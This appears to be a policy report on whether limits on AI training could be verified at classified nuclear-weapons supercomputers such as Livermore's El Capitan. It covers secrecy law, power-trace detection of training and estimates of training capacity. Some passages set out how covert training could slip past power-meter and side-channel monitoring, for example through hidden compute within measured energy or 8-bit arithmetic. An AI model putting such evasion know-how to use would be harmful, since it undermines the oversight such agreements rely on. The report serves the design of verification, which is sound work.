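# Classified nuclear weapons simulation on supercomputers and the verification of limits on AI training

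## Weapons supercomputers and the rule an inspector would check

Nuclear-armed states use large supercomputers to run secret simulations of their weapons. At least some of these machines contain the same kind of chip that companies use to train artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed international limits on how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. If such a limit ignored the weapons machines, they could be used for forbidden training without being checked. But an inspector who looked closely enough to rule out that training might also learn how a warhead works.

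Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), in California, designs nuclear weapons for the United States and houses El Capitan, the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in the country. Suppose that a limit on AI training is in force, and a foreign inspector standing outside the El Capitan building has to report whether anyone inside is training a forbidden AI model. A utility meter would show that the machine is drawing its usual 30 megawatts or so, which proves that it is computing but not what it is computing. The programs, the data and the records of past jobs would show that, but the laboratory keeps them secret.

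The visit is imaginary, but CNN reported in October 2026 that officials from the two governments whose consent would matter most, the United States and China, had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The sites included the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, one of which is Livermore. China raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The talks were informal and produced no agreement, and Reuters could not confirm them, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 noted in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026). Their reported purpose was to build trust over nuclear weapons, and no connection to AI was reported.

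### Why weapons laboratories simulate

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Until then, designers who doubted a warhead could set one off underground and measure what happened. In 1995 the government launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to settle such doubts without a nuclear explosion, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2024), which runs the three US weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The program keeps nuclear weapons certified as safe and reliable through simulation, laboratory experiments and surveillance of the weapons. The Advanced Simulation and Computing program, also begun in 1995, handles the computing and supplies the supercomputers.

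It became less certain that the United States would continue without explosive tests in late 2025, when President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many non-explosive ways. They added that later statements from the administration left the order's meaning unclear. In June 2026 the computing program was still assessing the stockpile without underground tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

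A weapons code is a program that simulates how a nuclear weapon behaves. It divides the weapon into a very large number of small cells and gives each one a material, temperature, pressure and velocity. It then uses the equations of physics to calculate the state of every cell a tiny fraction of a second later, and repeats the calculation from the new values until the event is over. Smaller cells give more detail, but halving their width in all three dimensions produces eight times as many of them. The program usually has to halve the time step as well, so the amount of arithmetic grows about sixteenfold.

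One run is seldom enough, so designers repeat a problem with slightly different inputs, such as an older material or a part at the edge of its manufacturing tolerance, to see how much the result changes. This repetition explains much of the demand for large machines. El Capitan can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution, according to LLNL (2026). If the problems ran one after another, each using the whole machine, a standard one would take about half a minute and a high-resolution one about eight and a half minutes.

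A government that has given up explosive nuclear tests would find weapons supercomputers very hard to do without. LLNL's *ASC Newsletter Volume 8 Issue 3* reports that Livermore's designers have already used El Capitan for simulations that support the laboratories' annual assessment of the condition of the stockpile. Livermore is also developing the W87-1, which it describes as the first modern warhead made entirely of newly manufactured parts, and it expects to certify the weapon without a nuclear explosion. Its scientists use simulations alongside data from experiments in which they detonate conventional explosives around non-nuclear components and fire a giant laser at small targets.

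### El Capitan

Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chipmaker AMD built El Capitan for about $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). The machine has more than 11,000 nodes, each roughly equivalent to a server, and about 44,000 AMD chips. Each chip combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, the type used for most AI training. At the dedication in January 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said El Capitan and AI systems use basically the same building blocks in a different configuration.

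Supercomputers are ranked by a standard test that measures how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan's score as 1.809 exaflops, or 1.809 billion billion operations a second. Its theoretical peak is about 2.8 exaflops. El Capitan led the TOP500 list from November 2024 until June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered at 2.198 exaflops. TOP500 (2026) announced that the top ten systems kept their places in the November 2026 list, so El Capitan remains second.

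Los Alamos and Sandia share El Capitan with Livermore, according to the defense-communications association AFCEA. The machine did unclassified science for its first months, and reporters toured the site. After one such tour, Salem's *Wrap up* (2024) reported that the laboratory planned to connect it to the classified network in mid-March 2025. About six months of preparation followed, and the machine entered production in September 2025, a date given in NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design, does unclassified work in the same data center. El Capitan's chips, speed and floor plan are therefore largely public, although its work is secret.

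### What a limit on AI training would count

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. A program feeds the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction with what came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Each shift takes a few multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that the total number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or 10^24 FLOP.

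The terms "exaflops" and "FLOP" are easy to confuse. Exaflops measure speed, like miles per hour, while FLOP measure a total number of operations, like miles. A limit on training applies to the total, which a slow machine can also reach if it runs for long enough.

No international limit on AI training is in force. The most detailed proposal for one is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, with a technical body to verify compliance. The draft's numbers are best guesses that negotiators could change, but they are specific enough to work out what an inspector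 at Livermore would have to confirm.

| What the draft counts | Line | What parties must do |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | above 10^24 FLOP | Prevent it |
| Operations in further training of a model that predates the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | Prevent it |
| Operations in one training run | between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report it beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
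| Chips in one place or one network | above 16 H100-equivalents | Declare the cluster and accept monitoring |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the amount at which the ban would begin.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limited the amount of computing instead, which is fairly easy to define and measure. According to the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods and lets the technical body propose lower thresholds.

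The rule covers chips because a finished training run leaves little for an outsider to find, whereas chips are expensive physical objects that come from few factories. It counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would double this speed by switching to 8-bit arithmetic but would keep the chips busy only half the time, so the two effects cancel out. Sixteen chips would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone who stays below the chip limit can do small training runs in private, but a forbidden run would take impractically long.

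El Capitan is far above that line. The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to that of sixteen H100s, and El Capitan has over 4,000 times as much. Its purpose would not exempt it. Scher and colleagues chose not to depend on a distinction between AI chips and other chips, since there is no sharp boundary. A cluster is covered if it has enough capacity and someone could configure its hardware for AI. Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer".

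For a weapons laboratory, declaration would be easier than the continuous on-site verification that follows. Within 120 days, the host state would have to register the location, number and type of the chips and how they connect, much of which is already public for El Capitan. The draft's verification methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations of what the chips are running, and reruns of declared work to check those declarations. Sensitive sites could get less intrusive verification, but if no method gives the technical body sufficient assurance, the host must turn the hardware off and inspectors must verify that it stays off.

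An inspector must determine whether anyone has used this machine to put more than 10^24 operations into adjusting the parameters of an AI model, or more than 10^22 without approval. This requires some evidence of what the operations were for, not just a count of the total, because physics simulations alone could exceed these limits. At its benchmark speed, El Capitan performs about 1.6 × 10^23 operations a day, so it could pass 10^24 within a week. Weapons codes run slower than the benchmark and would take longer to pass 10^24, but they would eventually do so.

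### The dilemma

Sharing that evidence is dangerous for the host. US law puts weapons design information in its own category, Restricted Data. In the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states also promised not "in any way" to help states without nuclear weapons make them. If an international inspectorate recruited staff from such states, as most do, a careless disclosure at Livermore could spread weapons knowledge as well as embarrass the United States. Other members of the AI agreement would also have reason to fear the spread of that knowledge.

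The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. A limit on AI training gives its parties full confidence only if they can check every machine large enough to break it.
2. El Capitan is large enough, and machines in other nuclear-weapon states may be.
3. To check such a machine, an inspector must learn something about the work it is doing.
4. An inspector who learned enough to rule out forbidden training would also learn weapons secrets.
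5. No nuclear-weapon state will let a foreign inspector learn those secrets.
6. No nuclear-weapon state will switch off the machines with which it certifies its weapons.

Nuclear-weapon states will keep running large supercomputers that nobody else can check, so no limit on AI training can give its parties full confidence.

The conclusion follows if all six premises hold, but some are weaker than others. The fifth and sixth describe what governments want, and little in the record of nuclear diplomacy suggests that this will soon change. The first is negotiable, since states might exempt the weapons machines and accept a small, known risk if a cap kept the exempt capacity low. Physical separation would weaken the second by keeping secret work on machines of little use for training and leaving the rest open to inspection. The argument depends most on the fourth. Training a model and simulating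 a warhead are very different computations, and telling them apart may take much less knowledge than learning anything useful about the warhead. Managed access, in which the host may hide what is sensitive but must still help the inspector, depends on that difference, as do instruments that examine the secret work and report only a yes or a no.

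## What is secret about a weapons simulation

US law makes much of the work on a weapons supercomputer secret, although some of it is far more sensitive than the rest. The dimensions of a warhead component and the annual electricity bill both reveal something about a weapons simulation, but any government would guard the dimensions more closely.

### Restricted Data

President Truman created the category of Restricted Data when he signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, according to a Department of Energy booklet. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, currently defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the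 category.

Most American government secrets become secret when an authorized official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. Officials must presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until the Energy Department's director of classification decides otherwise, so the output of a weapons simulation is secret before anyone has read it. According to the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters (2020), Restricted Data is never automatically declassified, and only the Department of Energy may declassify it. A leak does not automatically end the secrecy, and people with access must not confirm or expand on information that has become public. A Livermore engineer would therefore have to decline to answer if an inspector asked whether a published description of a weapons code was accurate.

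The same regulation bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or to prevent embarrassment, and bars the director from classifying new information if there is significant doubt about the need. A laboratory therefore could not legally label an illegal training run "Restricted Data" just to conceal it, but a foreign inspector would have no way of checking whether it had done so.

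To see Restricted Data, a person normally needs a background investigation, a Department of Energy clearance (Q is the higher of the two levels) and a work-related need to know the information. Some weapons data also falls into narrower need-to-know categories called Sigmas. The active ones are Sigma 14, 15 and 20, according to a Department of Energy order (2026). A foreign inspector would ordinarily have none of these permissions.

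Congress also barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories, unless the Energy Department grants a waiver. The ban is in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 and took effect in April 2025. Visitors from other countries that the department considers sensitive need a background review first. If the reciprocal visits that American and Chinese officials discussed in 2026 took place, the Chinese visitors would need waivers to go beyond the public areas.

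### The layers of a simulation

Scientists describe a problem to a simulation program by dividing an object into regions and giving each one a material and a starting condition. In his talk *Scientific Workflow Management Challenges and Tools* (2023), Rob Neely, who directed Livermore's weapons computing program, listed tasks that a scientist might one day give an AI assistant. One was to change the initial density of the steel in region ten to 8 grams per cubic centimeter. A complete set of such settings for a warhead would describe its design.

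| Layer | What it could reveal | Is it classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The physics and approximations that designers rely on | Documented |
| Input files | A weapon's shape, dimensions and materials | Documented |
| Material tables | How materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures | Documented for conditions reached in nuclear explosions |
| Results | Predicted performance, and often the design as well | Documented for weapons |
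| Job records | What the laboratory is working on, and when | Inferred to be sensitive |
| Power draw and network traffic | What kind of program is running, and for how long | Inferred to be sensitive |

Much of the public evidence on the upper layers comes from the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who copied weapons files onto portable tapes. Reno and Freeh (2000) told senators in *Statement for the Record* that the files included "electronic blueprints" of the exact dimensions and geometry of American nuclear weapons. A Senate Intelligence Committee hearing record also lists source codes that simulate a thermonuclear explosion and data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. A Los Alamos expert testified that the codes, data and input file could "change the global strategic balance" in the hands of someone who knew how to use them.

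Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh were defending a prosecution in which the government had indicted Lee on 59 counts and settled for a guilty plea to one. It never charged him with espionage. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected Chinese acquisition of weapons secrets, describes the information as not classified at the time, whereas Reno and Freeh maintained that the Energy Department had rated it Secret Restricted Data. The dispute was mostly about how secret and how damaging the files were. Both accounts are compatible with the point that a code, its inputs and its data tables together contain much of what a weapons designer knows.

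Facts about source code can be classified, as well as the code itself. The Energy Department has in the past treated the names of weapons codes as unclassified but every other description of them as classified. It has also classified the fact that a particular open program is useful for weapons design. An inspector could therefore learn a code's name but nothing official about what it does.

Whether the data in a material table is secret depends on the conditions it describes. The properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are generally public, but its properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumed secret if they are useful mainly for weapons. Material tables include equations of state, which relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature. Officials can declassify these in very small pieces. In March 2005, according to a list kept by the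 Federation of American Scientists, they declassified equation-of-state data for a single class of compounds, the monobismuthides of one actinide element.

A simulation's results can reveal its inputs. A long simulation periodically saves a restart file so it can resume after an interruption, and Neely's slides describe these files as very large and capturing the complete state of the problem. Someone who obtained one from a warhead simulation could probably reconstruct much of the design without seeing the original input.

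It is less clear whether job records and physical traces are secret. The regulation's lists of subjects presumed to be secret or open do not mention them. But the regulation also allows classification by compilation, in which facts that are harmless separately become secret because of what they reveal together. A year of job records could plausibly be classified this way.

Supercomputer logs often identify a program only by an uninformative name such as "a.out", the default for some compilers, according to *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020). A job's size, time and owner could still be revealing. Open computing centers publish such data for research, and *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) lists several archives, including one from Argonne National Laboratory. Network traffic can also be informative, even if nobody reads the messages. Copos and Peisert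 cite earlier work, some of it Peisert's own, that identified types of computation from the pattern of messages between processors.

### What the laboratories publish

The laboratories are, however, quite open about hardware. They have published details of El Capitan and figures for older weapons machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL Computing, From Architecture Guided Apps to Apps Guided Architectures 2021* (2021) lists Trinity, then the NNSA's main machine, as having 20,000 nodes, about a million processor cores and two petabytes of working memory.

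The laboratories also want chipmakers to design hardware that runs weapons codes well, but most of the chipmakers' engineers are not allowed to see the codes. The laboratories therefore write small public programs, usually called proxy applications, that put a similar load on a machine. Proxy applications are common in scientific computing, and *Preparing for the Future* (2022) notes that laboratories use them with vendors when the full programs are too complex or classified.

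Livermore's LULESH program imitates the calculation of a shock wave passing through material, using a mesh of cells that moves with the material. It solves one textbook problem, the blast from a sudden release of energy at a point. According to *Analytic Roofline Modeling and Energy Analysis of LULESH Proxy Application* (2024), the program divides its mesh into regions as if they held different materials, but every region contains the same ideal gas. A vendor can thus study how a program keeps track of many materials without learning how any real material behaves.

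The other well-known stand-ins deal with transport, the movement of particles or radiation through matter. Livermore's Kripke and Los Alamos's SNAP imitate particle transport, and Livermore's UMT imitates thermal radiation transport on an irregular mesh. The general subject is not secret, since the government has long acknowledged that weapons codes combine the flow of material, radiation transport and fusion.

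An inspector could use these programs to learn about how simulations load a machine. In each time step, LULESH calculates forces and new positions, exchanges the positions between processors, updates the material in each cell, and exchanges data again. McKinsey, Brink and Pearce (2026) measured Kripke and 46 short pieces of simulation code at Livermore, 13 of them derived from the laboratory's larger applications, in *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies*. On Nvidia H100 chips, about three-quarters of the pieces fell into a group whose speed depended mainly on moving data to and from memory. Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units much busier. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic might therefore help distinguish simulation from training, though the remaining quarter of the pieces were also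 heavy on arithmetic.

It is uncertain how well these measurements apply to a full weapons code. LULESH's developers modeled it on ALE3D, a Livermore program that handles several kinds of physics at once. *ScalSALE* (2022) reports that optimizations for LULESH shortened ALE3D's run time by only 20 percent, and concludes that LULESH is far from representing such programs. Outsiders can see what kinds of load a weapons code puts on a machine but not their proportions, which an inspector would need to recognize normal work.

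### Three records an inspector might request

The laboratory's total electricity use for a year would reveal very little. El Capitan's approximate power draw is already public, and at 30 megawatts it would use about 260 gigawatt-hours a year. An increase from one year to the next might suggest that the laboratory was busier, but it would not show why.

The total would do almost as little to rule out training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing could fit within a facility's measured energy use. They divided the energy into three parts:

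E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_h × C_h) + E_0

Here C_d is the number of declared operations and C_h the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h are the average energy that each kind of operation uses, and E_0 is the energy for cooling, idling and other overhead. The inspector knows only E and C_d. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the inspector has to accept any total that the declared work could have used at its most expensive. If the declared work in fact ran at its cheapest, the hidden work could be as large as:

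C_h = [(r_d,max − r_d,min) × C_d + ΔE_0] / r_h,min

where ΔE_0 is the uncertainty in the overhead. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's free time.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. El Capitan has different chips, but if the same share applied, 41 percent of a year's computing at its benchmark speed would be about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twenty times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

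Further restrictions on the host and more information for the inspector, including the ability to rerun the declared work, reduced the hidden share to 0.059. Rerunning the work is hardly an option at a weapons laboratory, because the inspector would need the weapons code and its inputs.

A detailed power trace is much more useful. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm and follows it as it drifts. In simulated power data with no attempt at concealment, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings taken at least twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With one reading a second, the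 detection rate fell to about a third.

That result is weaker evidence for a weapons laboratory than for a commercial data center. Kimpson and colleagues compared a facility training AI models with one using them to answer users' requests, not with one running physics simulations. They also warn that other programs with a cycle similar to training would set off the detector. A weapons code might do so, since LULESH alternates between calculation and communication in every time step. Whether a real weapons code alternated at the same pace as AI training would depend on the problem and the machine.

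Measuring closer to the chip makes workloads easier to identify. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Kimpson et al., 2026) uses recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. It reports that a probe on a chip's power cables, taking readings at 10 megahertz, separated training from other AI work and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. At El Capitan, however, such a probe would be inside the machine, within centimeters of chips processing weapons data.

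The detail that makes a power trace useful also makes it risky for the host. Copos and Peisert used a sensor to record the electrical current of a 36-node rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory 120 times a second. They ran scientific test programs 50 times each and trained a classifier on the recordings. Of the ten programs that ran long enough to analyze, the classifier identified three without error and another three with fairly high accuracy when nothing else was running on the rack. It did poorly on some of the rest, including programs whose power draw was nearly constant.

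Their method recognizes only programs it was trained on, and a foreign intelligence service presumably has no labeled recordings of American weapons codes. The service could still notice when an unfamiliar pattern recurred and compare the dates with public events in a warhead program. A device that analyzed the trace on site and released only a yes or a no might prevent this.

A list of job lengths from the period of a warhead certification contains no physics, but it may serve both sides worse. Training programs routinely save their progress and resume later, so a run lasting weeks can appear in the records as a series of short jobs. Weapons simulations use restart files similarly. The list would also omit how many chips each job used, so an inspector could not calculate how much computing had taken place.

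The list could nevertheless reveal how the certification was going. Livermore has published how many standard and high-resolution problems El Capitan can run in a day, so an analyst can roughly guess from a job's length what it might be. Suppose designers were certifying the W87-1, and after months of similar short jobs the list showed several weeks of much longer ones. A foreign analyst might infer that an experiment had surprised the designers and that they doubted the warhead. The analyst might be wrong, since a software upgrade could produce the same pattern, and there is no public record of anyone drawing such a conclusion from job lengths. A laboratory would still have good reason to withhold the list.

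### Inspectors from states without nuclear weapons

Besides having its own reasons for secrecy, the host has made promises to other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Hood, 2026, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*). In Article I, these five promised not to help any other country make nuclear weapons, and in Article II, the treaty's other members promised not to seek or receive such help. If an inspector from Brazil or Norway learned how to build a better warhead at Livermore, both the host and the inspector's government could be in breach. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, but its definition also places them outside the five, so an Indian inspector would raise the same problem for the host.

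Having only Americans and Chinese inspect each other's machines would mostly avoid this difficulty, because Article I's ban on assistance is meant to stop weapons from spreading beyond the five nuclear-weapon states. Russia has similarly argued that only people from nuclear-weapon states should verify nuclear disarmament. But the other members of an AI agreement would then have to take the word of the governments that own the weapons machines.

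Britain and Norway have examined how a mixed team might work. In a paper published by the United Nations (2010), they wrote that the host must manage access so that it complies with the treaty, and that the inspectors must avoid gaining information that could help spread nuclear weapons. Norway's defense research institute, FFI, also concluded that states without nuclear weapons can have a meaningful role if the sensitive information is properly protected.

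Britain and Norway rehearsed such an inspection in 2008 and 2009, according to a presentation by the UK government (2012). Norway played Torland, an imaginary nuclear-weapon state that invited inspectors to monitor the dismantling of an "Odin" bomb. Britain supplied the inspectors, who came from Luvania, an imaginary state without nuclear weapons. To stay within Articles I and II, the organizers used Norwegian facilities, a generic site layout and a substitute for the nuclear material. Both governments practiced the procedures, but because no real warhead was present, the exercise could not show how much of one an inspector from a non-nuclear state might lawfully see.

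Article I is narrower than Restricted Data in that it forbids only helping other countries to obtain nuclear weapons. An input file or a table of plutonium properties could plausibly do that. A power trace or a list of job lengths might expose American doubts about a warhead but would be of little use to anyone trying to build one. For those records, the main legal obstacle is the host's own secrecy rules, which the host can change without renegotiating a treaty.

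## How much AI training the machines could do

Secrecy at weapons laboratories matters to an AI agreement because at least one of their supercomputers, Livermore's El Capitan, is fast enough to train a forbidden model. Using the whole machine, Livermore could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in one or two days. The French and British weapons machines on public record are much slower, and too little is known about China's and Russia's to judge their speed.

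### A formula for training time

Four numbers determine roughly how long a training run takes:

time = training FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved)

El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, according to *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (2025), which describes a tsunami simulation that ran on nearly all of them. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) gives each chip's peak speed as 981 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Each chip has 228 compute units, which each do 2,048 operations per clock tick at 2.1 billion ticks a second. That is almost exactly the speed of an H100, so El Capitan has about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

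No program keeps every chip busy all the time. If a training run achieved 35 percent of the peak, the time to reach 10^24 FLOP would be:

10^24 / (44,544 × 9.81 × 10^14 × 0.35) ≈ 65,000 seconds, or about 18 hours

The machine would take about 76 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and would perform 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a full year. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which the draft treaty requires approval, in 11 minutes.

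These speeds are much higher than El Capitan's score on the TOP500 list because that test requires 64-bit numbers. AI training can use 16-bit numbers, which the chip's matrix units process far faster.

### The share of peak

The share of peak is the least certain of the four numbers. A manufacturer's peak assumes that every arithmetic unit is working at the chip's top clock speed. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran had an MI300A do nothing but repeat a single 16-bit matrix instruction. It reached 822 trillion operations a second, or 84 percent of the peak, because it ran below its top clock speed. They then timed AMD's software libraries, which AI programs call to multiply large matrices. The best rates were 565 to 590 trillion operations a second, or 58 to 60 percent of the peak. Training consists mostly of these multiplications, plus other work that uses the arithmetic units less efficiently,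 so 60 percent is a practical ceiling until the libraries improve.

Thousands of chips working together lose more time because they have to exchange results. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) lists figures from large language-model training tests. The best was 55 percent, on 12,288 Nvidia A100 chips, while two smaller tests on AMD chips achieved about 29 and 32 percent. The paper's own tests achieved 22 percent on 16,384 AMD MI250X chips in Frontier, an unclassified supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and 23 percent on 6,144 H100s elsewhere. Newer hardware does not guarantee a better result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady training on Nvidia B300 chips, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts.

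The Frontier test also allows a rough estimate for El Capitan, whose MI300A chips are one generation newer than Frontier's MI250X chips. Each MI250X in that test performed about 84 trillion useful operations a second. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that an MI300A completed a training step 1.94 times as fast as an MI250X. At that ratio, each of El Capitan's chips would perform about 164 trillion useful operations a second, or 17 percent of its peak. The ratio comes from training a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on single chips, so it may not hold for a large model on the whole machine.

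| Share of peak | Basis | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Frontier test, adjusted for newer chips | 37 hours | 156 days | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 35% | A well-tuned run | 18 hours | 76 days | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 60% | Fastest matrix multiplication measured on one chip | 11 hours | 44 days | 8.3 × 10^26 |

The range is wide, but even at 17 percent, El Capitan could exceed the draft treaty's limit in less than two days.

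A cheat might train faster by using 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran tried this, the MI300A multiplied large matrices almost twice as fast, but a training step became only 15 percent faster, partly because converting numbers between formats took time. The model also stopped improving, and its error ended up as much as 36 percent above that of the 16-bit version. However, they had not tuned their method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. An inspector would have to assume that a determined government could do the same.

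### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes working software, but training speed can depend heavily on how well the software is optimized. Zhou, Wang and colleagues used two Chinese supercomputers, LineShine and the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), to train models that predict the forces between atoms (*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2026). Optimizing their program cut the time for each training step of the largest model from 40.7 seconds to 8.14 seconds on an eighth of LineShine. The same training on CNIS became 2.9 times as fast.

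Engineers at Intel had a similar experience with Aurora, an American supercomputer built from Intel chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the training library they wrote, which has custom code for the slowest operations and features for recovering from faults. Their optimizations made training up to 1.71 times as fast. They trained two language models on 4 trillion tokens each, using 3,072 of Aurora's 127,488 processor tiles, or less than 3 percent of the machine. Even so, each run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the six-times rule and would have needed approval under the draft treaty.

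El Capitan's chips use an 8-bit number format that differs from the industry standard, and the usual 8-bit setting in PyTorch, the most widely used AI training software, returns invalid results on them. A laboratory with specialists in adapting programs to unusual hardware could probably work around such problems, but it might take months. Inspectors could rely on that delay only once, because the laboratory could reuse the software for every later run.

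Memory is not much of an obstacle. Vooturi and colleagues explain that a standard training method needs at least 16 bytes for each parameter, to store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a running record of past corrections. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 16 terabytes, which would fit on 125 of El Capitan's chips at 128 gigabytes each. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, but the machine can spread these over more than 44,000 chips.

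Storage is unlikely to be a problem either. At four bytes per token, 2.4 trillion tokens of training text would occupy about 10 terabytes. The tsunami simulation used 4.8 petabytes of El Capitan's memory, so one snapshot would be about 500 times as large as the text. Someone would have to bring the text into a classified network, but it would fit on a few hard drives.

Part of a large machine is usually out of service. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) reports that 10,752 of El Capitan's nodes, about 97 percent of the total, were available at the time of its tests. Spreading a fixed amount of work over more chips also reduces efficiency. When Zhou and colleagues went from an eighth of a machine to all of it without changing the amount of data in each training step, training their largest model became only about half as efficient on both LineShine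 and CNIS. They avoided most of this loss by increasing the data per step as they used more of the machine, which training methods allow only to a limited extent.

The largest loss to a weapons laboratory would be simulation time. At Livermore's published daily rates, a 76-day training run on the whole machine would displace about 227,000 standard problems or 13,000 high-resolution ones. Designers preparing the annual stockpile assessment would notice the loss. An 18-hour run would displace about 2,300 standard problems, no more than a long maintenance shutdown might.

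### Comparison with frontier training

Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. It added that outsiders' estimates of its training runs had typically been too high. A run of 10^26 FLOP is therefore a useful yardstick. By that measure, El Capitan could perform the final training run of a 2026 frontier model in about two and a half months, or five months at the lower efficiency. It could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in two to five days.

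Designing a training run is harder than performing it. Developers try out many training methods, data mixtures and model shapes before they commit to a final run, and Anthropic called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a developer used four times as much computing on experiments as on a final run of 10^26 FLOP, the whole project would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than El Capitan could supply in a year at 35 percent of its peak. A government could skip many of the experiments by copying a published method or obtaining one from a company, but doing so would not advance the frontier.

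Commercial developers have far more hardware. By 2025, the AI company xAI had put about 200,000 Nvidia chips into its Colossus data center in Memphis, giving it more than four times El Capitan's capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan would make up about 0.3 percent of that, and the world stock has grown since.

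### The other nuclear-weapon states

France publishes the most about its weapons supercomputers after the United States. The military division of its atomic energy commission, the CEA, designs French warheads. CEA's *Defence computing facilities* places the division's EXA1 supercomputer at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, in a computing complex reserved for defense programs. Data Center Dynamics reported the machine's purpose in *CEA's Military Applications Division launches EXA1 supercomputer for French nuclear weapons simulations*.

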